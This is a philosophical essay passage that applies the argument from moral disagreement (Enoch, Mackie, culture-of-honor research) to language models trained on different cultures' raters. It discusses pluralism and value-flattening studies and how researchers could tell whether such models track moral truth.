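The models' answers are also a poor guide to whether one pool is mistaken, but data about the raters may provide evidence. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, points out that people's views on controversial moral questions tend to match their interests, and that it would have been surprising if the American South had thought slavery wrong and the North had accepted it. Researchers could compare raters who hit their own children with raters who don't. If the "sometimes" answers in one pool come mostly from parents who would have to condemn themselves if they answered "never", that pool has a motive for error. Self-interest is a less plausible explanation when a parent who hits his children answers "never".

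### The argument from moral disagreement

Many people would say that if Americans and the Chinese disagree about a moral question, there is no fact about who is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes an ancient version of this argument from the Greek philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who inferred that since some people call good what others call bad, nothing is good or bad by nature.

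The simplest form of the argument from disagreement fails. In Enoch's example, the ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible and we think it impermissible, so there is supposedly no objective truth about slavery. It follows only that no truth about slavery has been accepted by everybody, since the Greeks who approved of it may have been wrong.

J. L. Mackie gave a better version in 1977, arguing that differences between moral codes are easier to explain if the codes reflect ways of life than if they are distorted perceptions of objective values. People approve of monogamy, he thought, because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Mackie's explanation is compatible with there being moral facts. It shows at most that moral disagreement gives realism no support.

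The argument needs a further premise to count directly against realism, such as the claim that people would agree about moral truths in favourable conditions. Realists could reject this premise by saying that moral truths are undiscoverable, but few want to, since moral facts that nobody can know would be of little use to anyone. They usually prefer to explain why people disagree about truths they could discover.

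One explanation for moral disagreement is that people disagree about the relevant facts. Enoch accepts this for many disputes, including some over how to treat the dead, but thinks it very unlikely to explain them all. He says that teaching a Nazi about the physiology of pain would not make the Nazi a supporter of human rights.

Some research on particular cultures supports this doubt. In 1954 the philosopher Richard Brandt reported differences in basic moral attitudes between the Hopi and white Americans that he could not trace to non-moral beliefs. Later, the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett studied violence among white Americans and found a "culture of honor" in the South that permits harsh responses to minor insults. They traced it to settlers from herding societies, where a violent reputation helped protect cattle from thieves. The philosopher John Doris and his colleagues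 tentatively argue that better information would not remove this difference between North and South.

Realists can reply that the people in such studies are not reasoning well enough for their disagreement to count. Robson (2022), in *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement*, applies this reply to a well-known case in which a magistrate can calm a mob by punishing an innocent person. He thinks the answers that antirealists cite show defects that ideal judges would not have, such as partiality. But there is no agreed list of such defects. Some philosophers would count the influence of emotion as one, while others think emotions help us see what matters.

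Self-interest is probably the realists' best explanation of moral disagreement, because it also accounts for why people disagree more about ethics than about mathematics, where they seldom have much to lose. Enoch's example is the view of the philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. Even if they are right, it isn't surprising that hardly anyone agrees, since people who agreed would have to give up most of their belongings or accept that they behave terribly. But realists' own moral beliefs may also serve their interests, so this explanation gives them a reason to doubt those beliefs too.

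Finally, realists point out that people disagree about much besides ethics. Philosophers, for example, disagree about causation, free will and whether moral disagreement refutes realism. If disagreement about a question showed that it had no true answer, the argument from disagreement would undermine its own conclusion. Mackie answered that scientists disagree because they lack evidence, whereas moral disagreement has a different source. Whether ethics differs in this way is an empirical question that is hard to settle.

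### What failed invariance shows

If the two models contradict each other about the same act, with the same facts and circumstances, and the question has one answer for everyone, at least one of them is wrong. The error is evidence against that model's tracking moral truth, but not proof that it never does, because even a model that usually tracks moral truth can make mistakes.

Disagreement between the models is much weaker evidence against the existence of a moral truth than against the models tracking it. Someone might think it 50% likely that there is a moral truth and, if there is, 10% likely that training made both models track it. Otherwise, they assume, the models copy their raters. They might also expect two tracking models to disagree on a dividing question 20% of the time, and two copying models 95% of the time. If the models disagree, the probability that both track moral truth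 falls from 5% to about 1%, but the probability that there is a moral truth falls only from 50% to 48%. The second probability changes little because this person already doubted that training would find the truth. Someone who was confident that good training would find it should lower their probability that there is a moral truth by more.

Disagreement also casts some doubt on the model that is right. Some philosophers argue that human disagreement shows moral beliefs to be unsafe, meaning that people could easily have reached false ones by the same method. This argument is hard to apply to people because Americans and the Chinese grow up with different schools, laws and religions, so it is unclear whether they use the same method. Fine-tuned copies of one model come closer to sharing a method, because they have the same base model, training procedure and settings, and differ only in their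 raters. If "never" is correct, the American-trained model reached it by a procedure that gives "sometimes" with other raters. A realist could answer that choosing good raters is part of the method, but would then need a way to recognise good raters without relying on the verdict in dispute.

### Invariance as a fault

Some researchers want models to differ in this way. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) argues that a universal moral code for AI is difficult or even impossible to construct, because cultures define morality differently. It therefore proposes that an AI should learn the values of the community it works in, as a child does. Oliveira and colleagues applied this idea in their Overcooked experiments, so the gap between their Latino and White agents counted as a success.

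The difficulty of agreeing on a code doesn't show that there is no moral truth, but the proposal doesn't depend on that conclusion. Enoch's warning against confusing practical reasons with reasons for belief applies here. A company might reasonably avoid imposing one country's opinions on another even if some of those opinions are true, so its tolerance would be no evidence that none of them are.

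Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how much of the variation in people's preferences today's models leave out. They recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "I'm struggling with a loss", and chose among four replies. Most sets of replies contrasted traditional with secular values, or security with self-expression. For example, replies to the message about loss might differ in whether they mentioned faith. The researchers then had 21 models write their own replies to the same requests, and GPT-4o classified them.

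People's preferences centred on the balanced replies, with many individuals on either side. In English, all 21 models leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive values. Only 41% of people scored at least as far in that direction as the lowest model scores. Some of the human spread must be noise, since each person's score on a dimension comes from about seven choices, but noise can't explain why every model was on the same side of the human average. However, these were preferences about a chatbot's replies, and someone who chooses a reply because they want comfort from their faith isn't making a moral judgment.

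If a test trains a model for each pool of raters using ordinary sampling, the models might agree only because the raters never saw the replies that would have divided them. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew four replies from a model in this way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one that favoured traditional values. Asking a model to write four replies representing diverse values raised this to 60%. Models fine-tuned to favour a particular set of values hardly changed when the replies came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models. When the replies were varied, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time.

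#### Alignment at the cost of diversity

Varied training data may not preserve differences between populations either. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, including China, Nigeria and the United States. They then asked the models to answer as particular people, such as a Chinese female teacher. For a question with $K$ ordered options, they scored the similarity of two answers as

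$$S(y_i, y_j) = 1 - \frac{|y_i - y_j|}{K - 1}$$

*Alignment* is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the real people it imitates. *Diversity* is the average of $1 - S$ between the model's answers when it imitates people from different countries.

A model's alignment can rise while its diversity falls to zero. Suppose Americans rate an act 2 out of 10 and Chinese people rate it 4. A model that answers 8 for Americans and 1 for Chinese people has an alignment of 0.5 and a diversity of 0.78. If fine-tuning teaches it to answer 3 for both groups, its alignment rises to 0.89 and its diversity falls to 0, although the diversity between the two groups' own ratings is 0.22.

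Similarly, fine-tuning in the experiment raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, while diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 in every model. Diversity among people was 37.9. Diversity fell about as much when the training data excluded American and Australian answers, so those two countries' opinions were not the cause.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang conclude that the models had anchored to majority opinion. The models did choose the most common human answer more often after training, but anchoring can't be the whole explanation. When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 54% of the human respondents answered "trust somewhat", yet nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Always giving the majority's answer would have scored higher on alignment.

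The fine-tuning also made every model family worse at imitating one Nigerian profile, and one Qwen model's alignment with that profile fell from 51.5 to 37.6. The experiment used small models and only supervised fine-tuning, so training on raters' preferences might flatten opinions less.

This diversity is between nationalities that one model imitates, so the collapse is not evidence that models trained on separate pools would agree. It does show how a researcher could produce invariance by accident. If training on all 14 countries flattened the differences between them, a single model might give the same verdict whatever nationality the prompt assigned, and the researcher could mistake this for conviction.

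#### One result, two judgments

Suppose the models trained on American and on Chinese feedback both answer that the beating with the belt is never justifiable. Someone testing for moral truth would find this agreement promising, as long as the pretraining text can't explain it. Someone who wants culturally attuned models would conclude that the Chinese-trained model has failed, because it hasn't learned what most of its raters believe. If that model answers "sometimes" instead, the two would reverse their judgments.

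The two sides can agree on some questions. Realism, as Enoch defines it, claims only that some moral truths are objective, so other values may hold in one culture and not in another. For example, mentioning God in a condolence message can be appropriate for one mourner but not for another. Attunement is much less attractive when the question is whether someone may be harmed, because an AI that learned its values from a community of slave owners would approve of slavery, and attunement gives no grounds for calling this an error.

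Before training, researchers should record which moral questions they think have one answer for everyone and which they expect to have answers that vary by culture. Otherwise they could interpret any agreement between the models as moral insight and any disagreement as respect for culture, and no result would count against the claim that the models track moral truth.
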